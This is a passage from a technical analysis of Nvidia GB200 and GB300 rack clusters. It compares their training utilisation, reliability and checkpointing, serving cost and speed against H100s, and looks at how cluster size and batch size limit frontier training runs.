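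For the DeepSeek-V4 layer in the example above, their program took 1.39 milliseconds for the forward pass, compared with 2.56 for the fastest alternative. The arithmetic would take 0.38 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so even the faster program used about 27% of the chip's capacity. In Cursor's own training system, on 512 GB300 chips, the new program raised throughput by 41% over Cursor's previous software, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per chip. A lab whose existing software was better than Cursor's old software would gain less. Cursor now uses the program to train its Composer models on tens of thousands of chips.

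### Cost per chip and break-even speed

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an H100 server and $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, including networking and storage. That is about $31,000 per H100 chip and $54,000 per GB200 chip. After adding operating costs such as electricity, they estimated that the total cost of a GB200 chip was about 1.6 times that of an H100.

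The cost of a calculation is a chip's hourly cost divided by the useful work it does in an hour. If a GB200 chip costs 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, it has to do 1.6 times as much work per hour for each calculation to cost the same. Its peak speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, so it breaks even if its utilisation is at least about 63% of the H100's. Downtime also reduces the useful work a cluster does. If a GB200 cluster trains twice as fast as an H100 cluster while running, but is productive 72% of the time instead of 90%, its effective speedup is 2 × 0.72 / 0.90 = 1.6, which only offsets the higher hourly cost.

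By then the H100 was hard to beat because engineers had spent two years improving its software. Patel and Nishball report tests that ran Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own H100 cluster. For GPT-3 on 128 chips, utilisation rose during 2024 from 34% to 54% at 16 bits and from 29.5% to 39.5% at 8 bits, with no change to the hardware. For Llama 3 405B, it stayed at about 54% at 16 bits and 43% at 8 bits as the tests went from 576 to 2,304 chips. These conditions were favourable, and Meta reached only 41% at 16 bits when it trained that model on about 16,000 H100s. Even against the 43% figure at 8 bits, a GB200 chip would need about 27% utilisation to break even.

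DeepSeek-V3 is a more demanding test because of its expert traffic. Nvidia's Megatron Core software reached 368 TFLOP/s (trillion useful operations a second) per chip on H100s. Nvidia reports 606 for early GB200 runs, 1.65 times as much. If those runs also used 8-bit numbers, utilisation was only 12%, and the GB200 barely justified its price even before accounting for any downtime.

NVIDIA later reached 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip on 256 GB300s. It almost certainly used MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, since it describes using that format for its benchmark runs of the same model in June. If so, the result is 33% of the chip's dense 8-bit peak. NVIDIA also reports a speed of 6,338 tokens per second per chip. Counting 6 operations per active parameter for each token gives about 1,410 TFLOP/s, or 28% of peak, so NVIDIA's figure presumably includes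 attention and other work that this estimate leaves out.

By NVIDIA's figures, the GB300 is 2.7 times as fast as the early GB200 results and 4.5 times as fast as the H100. The GB200 and GB300 have the same peak 8-bit speed, so faster arithmetic circuits can explain very little of the gap between them. The GB300 has a higher power limit and more memory, which lets engineers avoid some recalculation and spread the model over smaller groups of chips. Software accounts for much of the rest. In the three months to June, NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s without changing the hardware. The same model reached 1,025 TFLOP/s per chip with Google's JAX framework, 38% less than with Megatron Core.

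All these DeepSeek-V3 speeds come from NVIDIA, whose own engineers achieved them on a few hundred chips. NVIDIA also found that Megatron Core kept 98.5% of its speed per chip at 1,024 chips, but a frontier run uses far more chips than that.

### Training benchmarks

MLPerf Training is a benchmark in which companies measure how long their systems take to train a model to a set level of accuracy. The industry group MLCommons publishes the results twice a year. NVIDIA cites a round from late 2025 in which the GB200 trained the largest model three times as fast as NVIDIA's Hopper chips, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. This agrees with Patel and Nishball's estimate that the GB200 costs 1.6 times as much, since 3 divided by 1.6 is about 1.9. The speedup is larger than the difference in peak speed, so some of it must also come from higher utilisation or from using numbers with fewer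 bits.

The benchmark has included DeepSeek-V3 since June 2026. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) lists the times that CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported for GB300 clusters of three sizes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) compares the largest of these with a GB200 cluster of the same size. The results for 1,024 chips come from NVIDIA (2026) and are from the latest round, published on 16 November.

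| Round | System | Chips | Time (minutes) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 456 |
| June 2026 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| June 2026 | GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| June 2026 | GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| November 2026 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

Quadrupling the number of GB300s from 2,048 to 8,192 made training only 2.7 times as fast, so it used 46% more chip-hours. Each chip has less work per step in the larger cluster, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. A real training run can avoid some of this loss by processing more text per step, up to a limit.

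Vera Rubin was twice as fast as the GB300 at 1,024 chips and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast in the other six tests, although its peak 8-bit speed is 3.5 times as high. A likely reason, at least for the mixture-of-experts models, is that the links between chips sped up less than the chips themselves. Sul and colleagues calculate that Rubin's NVLink is only 1.67 times as fast as the GB300's, so the chips wait for data more often.

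The largest entries in November used 10,240 chips. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia ran one on GB300s and Microsoft Azure ran another on GB200s. These tests show that large clusters can work efficiently for a few minutes, but a real training run has to continue for weeks.

### Failures and checkpoints

Suppose each chip, together with its share of the memory, cables and other equipment, interrupts the run once every T hours on average, independently of the others. Then n chips cause n/T interruptions per hour, and the average time between them is

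M = T / n.

A single fault usually stops the whole training run, because the other chips can't finish the step without the missing results. Doubling the number of chips therefore halves the mean time between interruptions. If that mean is M hours, the chance of running for t hours without an interruption is e^(−t/M).

The best-known record comes from Meta, which in 2024 reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 30 minutes, about 47 times a day. The chance of an hour without an interruption would fall from 72% to 14%. (An MLPerf run of two minutes on 8,192 chips would hit a failure about once in 180 attempts.)

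To avoid starting again from the beginning, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other values it needs to continue. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. Let C be the time for which saving stops the training, τ the interval between checkpoints, and R the time needed to restart. An interruption comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys τ/2 of work. The lost share of time is approximately

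C/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M.

Restarting costs the same whatever the interval, so only the first two terms matter for choosing τ. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−C/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives τ = √(2CM).

John Young published this formula in 1974. The table applies it to Meta's failure rate, with assumed times for saving and restarting.

| Chips | Time between interruptions | Time to save | Time to restart | Best interval | Share of time lost |
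|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 35% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 2.3 minutes | 11% |

A cluster with six times as many chips has to save and restart about six times as fast to lose the same share of training time. For a model whose parameters and running averages take up 10.8 terabytes, saving in five seconds would require storage that accepts 2.2 terabytes a second. Engineers can avoid needing such fast storage by first copying the data to the memory of the Grace processors, which can pass it on to storage while training continues. The data fits because each superchip has more Grace memory than its two Blackwell chips have together.

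Meta's failure rate is only a rough guide for a GB200 cluster, because the equipment is different and operators have had time to learn. A clear advantage of the newer chips is that fewer are needed, since 40,000 of them match the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. If each failed as often as an H100, the smaller cluster would stop every 76 minutes, compared with every 30 minutes for the H100 cluster.

The disadvantage is that more chips depend on shared parts. A fault in an H100 server normally affects eight chips, but a fault in the NVLink cabling of a GB200 rack can disrupt a group of experts spread over 64 chips. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper backplane holding this cabling was still unreliable after long tests before use. Operators also complained that Nvidia's tools for finding faults in the backplane were inadequate.

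Leaving some chips free in each rack helps with smaller faults. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*, a Microsoft blog post by azinheidarshenas (2026), describes an MLPerf run on 8,192 GB200 chips in 128 racks. That is 64 chips per rack, which leaves two of the 18 compute trays unused. In a long run, engineers could move work from a broken tray to one of these and keep the group of 64 together on NVLink. The drawbacks are that 11% of the rack's chips sit idle and that spare trays don't help if the backplane fails.

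### The first frontier models trained on GB200

By August 2025, about 17 months after Nvidia announced the GB200, no lab had completed a frontier-scale training run on it. Patel and Nishball wrote that even the most experienced operators could not yet do so, and that labs were still using H100s, H200s (H100s with more memory) and Google's TPUs. They blamed the backplanes and immature software, but expected large improvements by the end of the year.

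OpenAI's models followed roughly that schedule. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI used both Hopper and GB200 systems for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, then trained and served GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, entirely on GB200s. NVIDIA does not break this down by stage of training. Labs often make a new model by training an existing one further, so some of the earlier training behind GPT-5.3 Codex may have run on other hardware.

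The evidence for very large runs is stronger for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. NVIDIA says that it and OpenAI set up the first GB200 cluster with 100,000 chips, and that the cluster completed several large training runs. The figure counts single chips, so the cluster is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. NVIDIA calls GPT-5.5 "the product of that infrastructure", which strongly suggests that OpenAI trained the model there, though not necessarily on all 100,000 chips at once.

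NVIDIA also claims that the cluster set a new standard for reliability, but it gives no failure rate or figure for lost time. The completed runs show that operators had controlled the problems of 2025 well enough to train frontier models. But without knowing how much capacity the cluster lost to failures, we can't tell how far the GB200 exceeded its break-even speed in practice.

Customers' own reports, such as Reflection's on Beam and Cursor's on Composer, support the view that the racks had become usable for long jobs.

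## Serving models on GB200 clusters

A GB200 chip is roughly three times as fast as an H100 in training, but in some serving tests it produces 30 or even 100 times as many tokens. The advantage is larger in serving because generating an answer depends more on memory and on the links between chips than on arithmetic. The gap varies with how fast each user's answer has to arrive.

### Prefill and decode

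A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one forward pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so each needs its own forward pass.

Both phases store intermediate results for every token because attention reuses them for later tokens. With this store, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step, but the cache takes up memory. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates about 500 megabytes for 8,192 tokens in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model the size of DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek designed the model to keep the cache small.

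A mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active per token, takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. That is too much for two Blackwell chips to hold, but only 4% of a GB200 rack's memory.

To generate one token for one user, the chips must read the 30 billion active parameters, which take up 15 gigabytes. At one chip's memory speed of 8 terabytes a second, reading them takes 1.9 milliseconds. The 60 billion arithmetic operations take 6 microseconds at the chip's peak 4-bit speed, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

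Processing tokens from many users together, as a batch, remedies this because each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. A Blackwell chip can do 1,250 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two parameters, which require four operations per token, so each parameter has to be used for about 310 tokens before arithmetic takes as long as reading. In the example, each token uses only 3% of the parameters, so the batch needs about 10,000 tokens. Prefill reaches that size with one or two long prompts. Decode would need 10,000 users at once, so memory bandwidth usually limits it.

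### Speed per user and number of users

Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because every user has a different one. If P is the size of the parameters, n the number of chips sharing them, u the number of users per chip, K the size of each user's cache and B the memory bandwidth of a chip, one decode step takes at least

t = (P/n + u × K) / B.

Each user gets 1/t tokens a second, and each chip produces u/t. The table uses the model above, with 500 megabytes of cache per user, and compares Blackwell chips in groups of 8 and 72.

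| Tokens/s per user | Users per chip, group of 8 | Users per chip, group of 72 | Tokens/s per chip, group of 8 | Tokens/s per chip, group of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 195 | 306 | 9,750 | 15,300 |
| 100 | 35 | 146 | 3,500 | 14,600 |
| 150 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 13,900 |

At 100 tokens a second, a chip can read 80 gigabytes per step. In a group of eight, its share of the parameters uses up 62.5 of those, but in a group of 72 it uses only 7 and leaves the rest for users' caches. The larger group can therefore serve four times as many users per chip at the same speed. At 150 tokens a second, the group of eight can't even read the parameters in time. (It could still serve a handful of users, whose tokens would need only some of the experts.)

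Spreading experts this widely requires fast links. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges between chips for each forward pass, or one every 83 microseconds at 100 tokens a second. Engineers can also spread experts over several eight-chip servers, but most exchanges then use the slower scale-out network.

The formula leaves out these exchanges, which matter more as the steps get shorter. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives measurements from May 2026 for GB200 racks and for eight-chip servers with B200s, which are nearly the same chip. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens long, and the figures count the tokens in both.

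| Tokens/s per user | GB200, tokens/s per chip | B200, tokens/s per chip | Ratio | GB200, cost per million tokens | B200, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | $0.07 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | $0.32 | $0.93 |
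| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

The rack's advantage peaks at 125 tokens a second and disappears at low and very high speeds. At low speeds, eight chips can read all the parameters in time. At very high speeds, the batches are so small that most of each step is taken up by fixed delays, which more bandwidth doesn't shorten. In an August example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, eight B200s had enough memory bandwidth to run GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. The best conventional software on any system reached 256, partly because it runs each step as many small programs that take time to start and stop. TileRT, which runs the whole step as one program, reached 494 on eight B200s, but it can serve only one user at a time.

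On the GB200, generating an answer at 250 tokens a second costs about 76 times as much per token as generating it at 25. A company short of chips can therefore serve more people by slowing everyone's answers, or charge extra for speed. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off on B200s without changing the hardware.

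Software can also improve speed and cost. In speculative decoding, a small model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in a single forward pass. Each correct prediction saves one round of reading the parameters. On GB300 racks at 150 tokens a second per user, speculative decoding cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a bigger gain than most chip changes bring.

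### Separate chips for prefill and decode

When one group of chips handles both prefill and decode, new prompts interrupt the answers in progress. Prefilling the example's 8,192 tokens takes one chip at least 49 milliseconds at peak arithmetic speed, but a user receiving 100 tokens a second expects one every 10 milliseconds. Large services therefore run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, but the KV cache then has to move from one group to the other. Moving 500 megabytes at full speed takes 10 milliseconds over one scale-out connection, or 0.6 milliseconds over NVLink.

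Operators can then size each group for its work. For prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, the cheapest set-ups that Patel and colleagues tested used up to four times as many prefill groups as decode groups. The set-ups that answered fastest used three or four decode groups for each prefill group. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that, in a 2025 MLPerf test with Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 racks that split prefill from decode produced nearly 50% more output per chip than B200 servers that did not. Some of that gain may come from the rack rather than the split.

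The two phases can use different kinds of chips. On 1 December, NVIDIA and the chip company Cerebras announced a design in which GB300 racks do the prefill and Cerebras' CS-3 machines do the decoding. Each CS-3 has only 44 gigabytes of memory, but the memory sits on the chip and delivers 21,000 terabytes a second, 36 times as much as a whole GB300 rack. The trillion-parameter example would need at least 12 of these machines just to hold its parameters. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that neither company has published a speed for the combination. NVIDIA also sells its own decode machine, the Groq 3 LPX, for use alongside Vera Rubin racks.

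SemiAnalysis considers Groq's chips too expensive to serve tokens at scale on their own, although some customers will pay for their speed. They are also less flexible. An operator can move ordinary Blackwell chips between prefill and decode within hours as demand changes, but a company that buys too many decode machines cannot switch the extra ones to prefill.

### The "30 times faster" claim

NVIDIA has advertised since 2024 that the GB200 NVL72 serves trillion-parameter models 30 times as fast as the H100. The underlying figures in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026) are 116 output tokens per second per chip for the GB200 NVL72 and 3.5 for the H100. NVIDIA still labels both figures as projections.

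The conditions include a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, prompts of 32,768 tokens, and answers of 1,024 tokens. The first token must arrive within 5 seconds, and later tokens must follow every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second. The H100s have to communicate between servers over the slower scale-out network.

*Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) showed how these choices favour the GB200. On the launch slide, the older chips used 8-bit numbers while the GB200 used 4-bit ones. In their simulation, using the same format for both reduced the gain to about 18-fold. The slide's comparison also split every multiplication across 64 of the older chips, although NVLink connected them only in groups of eight. The constant exchanges between servers made this the worst available way to divide the model.

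The long prompts and the 5-second limit matter too. Prefill depends on arithmetic, so the slower chip can't take many long prompts at once without missing the limit. That forces it into small batches, which are inefficient for decoding. With prompts of 512 tokens and answers of about 2,000, the simulated gain was less than eightfold. (Patel and Nishball compared the GB200 with the H200, not the H100.)

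NVIDIA's figures suggest that the rack accounts for only a small part of the 30-fold gain. The datasheet projects 58 tokens per second per chip for an eight-chip B200 server under almost the same conditions. The rack doubles that rate, and the rest of the gain comes from the newer chip, its number format and the weak H100 baseline.

Measurements have since exceeded the claim, though under different conditions. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, on systems that NVIDIA and AMD provide and help to tune. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that the GB200 produced up to 98 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per chip as the H100, at 116 tokens a second per user, and concluded that NVIDIA had promised too little. The H100s were a much fairer baseline this time because they used wide expert parallelism and separate prefill, although the GB200 again used 4-bit precision and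 the H100s 8-bit.

But 116 tokens a second is close to the H100's top speed, so each H100 serves very few users and the ratio becomes very large. At 40 tokens a second, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s, which is perhaps 15 times as many per chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* shows the same pattern with both chips running at 8 bits. The last column adjusts for the GB200's higher hourly cost, which is $1.86 compared with $1.17 for the H100.

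| Tokens/s per user | GB200, cost per million tokens | H100, cost per million tokens | Cost ratio | Implied tokens per chip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 7 | 11 |
| 77 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 16 | 25 |
| 100 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 20 | 31 |

So a 30-fold gain is real for a large mixture-of-experts model that has to answer quickly. These tests don't confirm it at the 20 tokens a second that NVIDIA specified, where the gain is probably smaller unless the prompts are very long. The gain also depends on the set-up. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* reports a test with four GB300 chips and 16 H100s in which the newer chips were only six times as fast.

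### NVIDIA's 2026 claims and agent traffic

*New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, an NVIDIA blog post (Eassa, February 2026), reports that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times the output per megawatt of Hopper and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Both figures are maximums, reached at high speeds per user. NVIDIA gave the same two figures for the GB200 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but didn't state the test conditions. NVIDIA's GB300 product page has a different 50x figure, calculated by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed per user by a fivefold gain in output per megawatt, so it doesn't mean that an operator gets 50 times as many tokens.

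An old baseline can also inflate a comparison. In July, CoreWeave reported that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but it used GB200 results from 2025. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared Vera Rubin with current GB300 results instead. The gain was about twofold at up to 100 tokens a second per user and fourfold at around 200.

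Most of these tests use prompts of a fixed length, but coding agents resend a growing conversation with each request. SemiAnalysis' newer test, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions, in which the median request has 140,000 tokens and the system can take nearly all of them from an existing KV cache. On this traffic, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at as little as a tenth of the cost. On the older fixed-length test with DeepSeek R1, the energy advantage was up to 40-fold.

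The rack's advantage over eight-chip servers is also less consistent here. At 110 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 14% more tokens per chip on B200 servers than on GB200 racks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, a GB300 rack produced 2.4 times as many tokens per chip as the B200s at 96 tokens a second per user. At 50, the same report found that the rack cost 54% more per token than the B200s. The software that directs requests and caches can become the bottleneck before the links do, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVL72*, so these results could change quickly as the software improves.

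### Reinforcement learning needs serving capacity

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts at tasks token by token, as it does when answering a user, so training speed depends partly on serving speed. Reflection's Beam, for example, made about one attempt per chip every four minutes.

Generation usually takes more than half of the time in each reinforcement learning training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, and found 49% to 58% in its own tests. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) measured 66% to 73% on maths problems and 56% on office tasks with tools. Many of these tests used models far smaller than frontier models, so the share may differ at leading labs.

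If generation takes a share f of each step and becomes s times as fast, the whole step speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If generating answers takes 70% of training time, generating them ten times as fast makes training 2.7 times as fast. In one test with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *TAILROLL* (2026) cut generation time by 34% and the time for the whole training step by 22%.

No user is waiting for the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, so they can be generated in large, efficient batches. But a few attempts run much longer than the others. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds but the last took 88. For most of that time, the chips were decoding a tiny batch. The trainer can avoid the wait by starting the next step early, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version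 of itself, which can reduce accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore benefits from chips that are efficient with large batches and also fast with small ones.

Reinforcement learning also makes chips that can switch jobs useful. The same Blackwell chips can generate attempts, adjust the parameters and serve users when demand rises, while a machine built only for decoding can't take over the training. The probabilities calculated during generation also have to agree with those calculated in training, so a lab may be unable to use the 4-bit number formats behind some of the serving records.

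A lab that owns both GB200 racks and H100s will often do best to use the racks for serving and generating attempts, where they can be 10 to 30 times as productive per chip. The gap is much smaller in ordinary training and small experiments. For new purchases, racks make most sense for serving large mixture-of-experts models at about 75 to 200 tokens a second per user. Eight-chip B200 servers can do as well with smaller models or at the highest speeds, and they work in air-cooled buildings.

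## How cluster size limits the largest training run

The largest training run a lab can do depends on how many chips it can use for one job, and for how long:

training compute in FLOP = chips × dense peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would therefore do

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

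which is about 14 times the outside estimate for GPT-4. For 8-bit training, which has twice the peak, the table assumes 30% utilisation, close to Nvidia's best results for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 chips, so the net gain is 1.5-fold.

| Cluster | 16-bit, 90 days | 8-bit, 90 days | 8-bit, 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
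| 400,000 Blackwell chips | 3.1 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

These figures assume that the cluster never stops. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of chips. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there and reports that more than 85% of the time in the main phase went into useful training. Multiplying by 0.85 would cut the 16-bit figure for 400,000 chips to 2.6 × 10^27. The runs had one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours, about the same as the 51,000 for Llama 3 in 2024, so the newer racks were no more reliable per chip than H100 servers. Meta has since raised the interval to 54,000 chip-hours, partly through firmware fixes.

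Utilisation can also be far below 40%. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is publicly training a mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the run uses 11 GB200 racks and a total of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 792 chips would finish in 40 days at 40% utilisation, so three months implies about 18% of the 16-bit peak, including any downtime. The team had to write its own software for expert parallelism, and a frontier lab should do better, but the 40% column is optimistic for mixtures of experts.

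### How long a run can last

A lab with a small cluster could train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But it estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of compute, because they have to start earlier, with older chips and methods.

Suppose a lab wants a model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate k, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

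L × e^(−kL),

which is greatest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI puts progress in methods at 3-fold a year and in chip performance per dollar at 1.35-fold. That makes k = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in these rates, Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months.

Labs have reason to stop well before that. Going from 90 days to 8.6 months takes 2.9 times as much compute, but by this formula the result is worth only 1.5 times as much. If training times keep growing as they have, they will reach the limit around 2027, and further growth in compute will have to come from more or faster chips.

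### The largest runs so far

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used an estimated total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 23 times as much as GPT-4 and about 50 times as much as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

Few developers publish such numbers, so researchers usually calculate them from the chips and time used, or from the model's size and the amount of training text. When those are missing, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence that more compute leads to higher scores. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that the data include fine-tuning as well as the main training phase, and aren't adjusted for number format, so a lab that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can report a larger run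 on the same chips.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues from Grok 4, a frontier training run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, which would take 400,000 Blackwell chips about 90 days at 8-bit precision. It is not publicly known whether any lab has trained a model at this scale. OpenAI's cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips could do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the Grok 4 figure, so some lab has probably exceeded Grok 4's training compute by now. But Nvidia and OpenAI haven't said how long the training runs on that cluster lasted or how many chips each used.

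### Why extra chips help less and less

With data parallelism, every extra copy of the model needs its own text at each step, so the batch grows with the cluster.

The program uses each batch to estimate which way to adjust the parameters. Doubling a small batch makes this estimate much more accurate, so the model needs only about half as many steps. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little to it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula from earlier research. If B is the batch size and D_min is the least text that can bring the model to a given level of error, the text it actually needs is

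D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit),

where B_crit is the critical batch size. Dividing by B gives the number of steps:

S = D_min/B + D_min/B_crit.

The second term doesn't depend on B, so no cluster, however large, can finish in fewer than D_min/B_crit steps. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum amount of text and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times as large cuts the number of steps by 45% but needs 5.5 times as much text, and so 5.5 times as much compute.

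Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras fitted these curves to hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text and doesn't depend on model size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats it as growing roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and extrapolates to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 95 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million.

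The figure for 2,000 trillion tokens is a large extrapolation, since one of the larger tests in *Power Lines* used only about 100 billion. There is also little evidence on the related question of which batch size gives the best final model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes this to the prohibitive cost of the experiments.

### How larger NVLink groups keep batches small

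A lab can add chips without enlarging the batch if more of them work on the same text. Tensor parallelism does this, but in practice only within an NVLink group.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which formed 2,048 groups of eight. If each group works on one passage of 8,192 tokens, the whole cluster works on 16.8 million tokens at once, which matches Meta's batch size of about 16 million. Pipeline parallelism doesn't reduce this number, because each stage has to work on a different passage to stay busy.

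The table shows the same calculation for three clusters with about the same peak speed. The last column assumes a run that needs at least 100 trillion tokens, for which the square-root rule gives a critical batch size of about 250 million.

| Cluster | Chips per group | Passages at once | Tokens per step | Extra text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 H100s | 8 | 125,000 | 1,020 million | 410% |
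| 400,000 Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers | 8 | 50,000 | 410 million | 160% |
| 400,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks | 72 | 5,600 | 46 million | 18% |

By this estimate, a million H100s would spend most of their time processing text that a cluster of GB200 racks wouldn't need to process. Part of the difference comes from the GB200's faster chips, because a cluster needs fewer of them and so has fewer groups, but most of it comes from the larger NVLink group.

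This best case for the rack requires all 72 chips to share every multiplication, which is efficient only for very large models. If engineers use smaller groups within the rack, the batch grows again. They can also divide a passage between groups, but this adds traffic. Still, a lab with H100s would have reached the critical batch size at a much smaller scale.

### Training across several sites

A training run can span several data centres, though engineers used to assume that it needed all its chips in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023. Companies now have a stronger reason to do the same, because few sites can supply enough power for the largest clusters. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on "scale-across" networks, which link data centres into one cluster.

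Sites usually divide the work by data parallelism, so they exchange only their summed gradients, once per step. Each exchange takes the size of the data divided by the link's bandwidth, plus the time light takes to travel between the sites.

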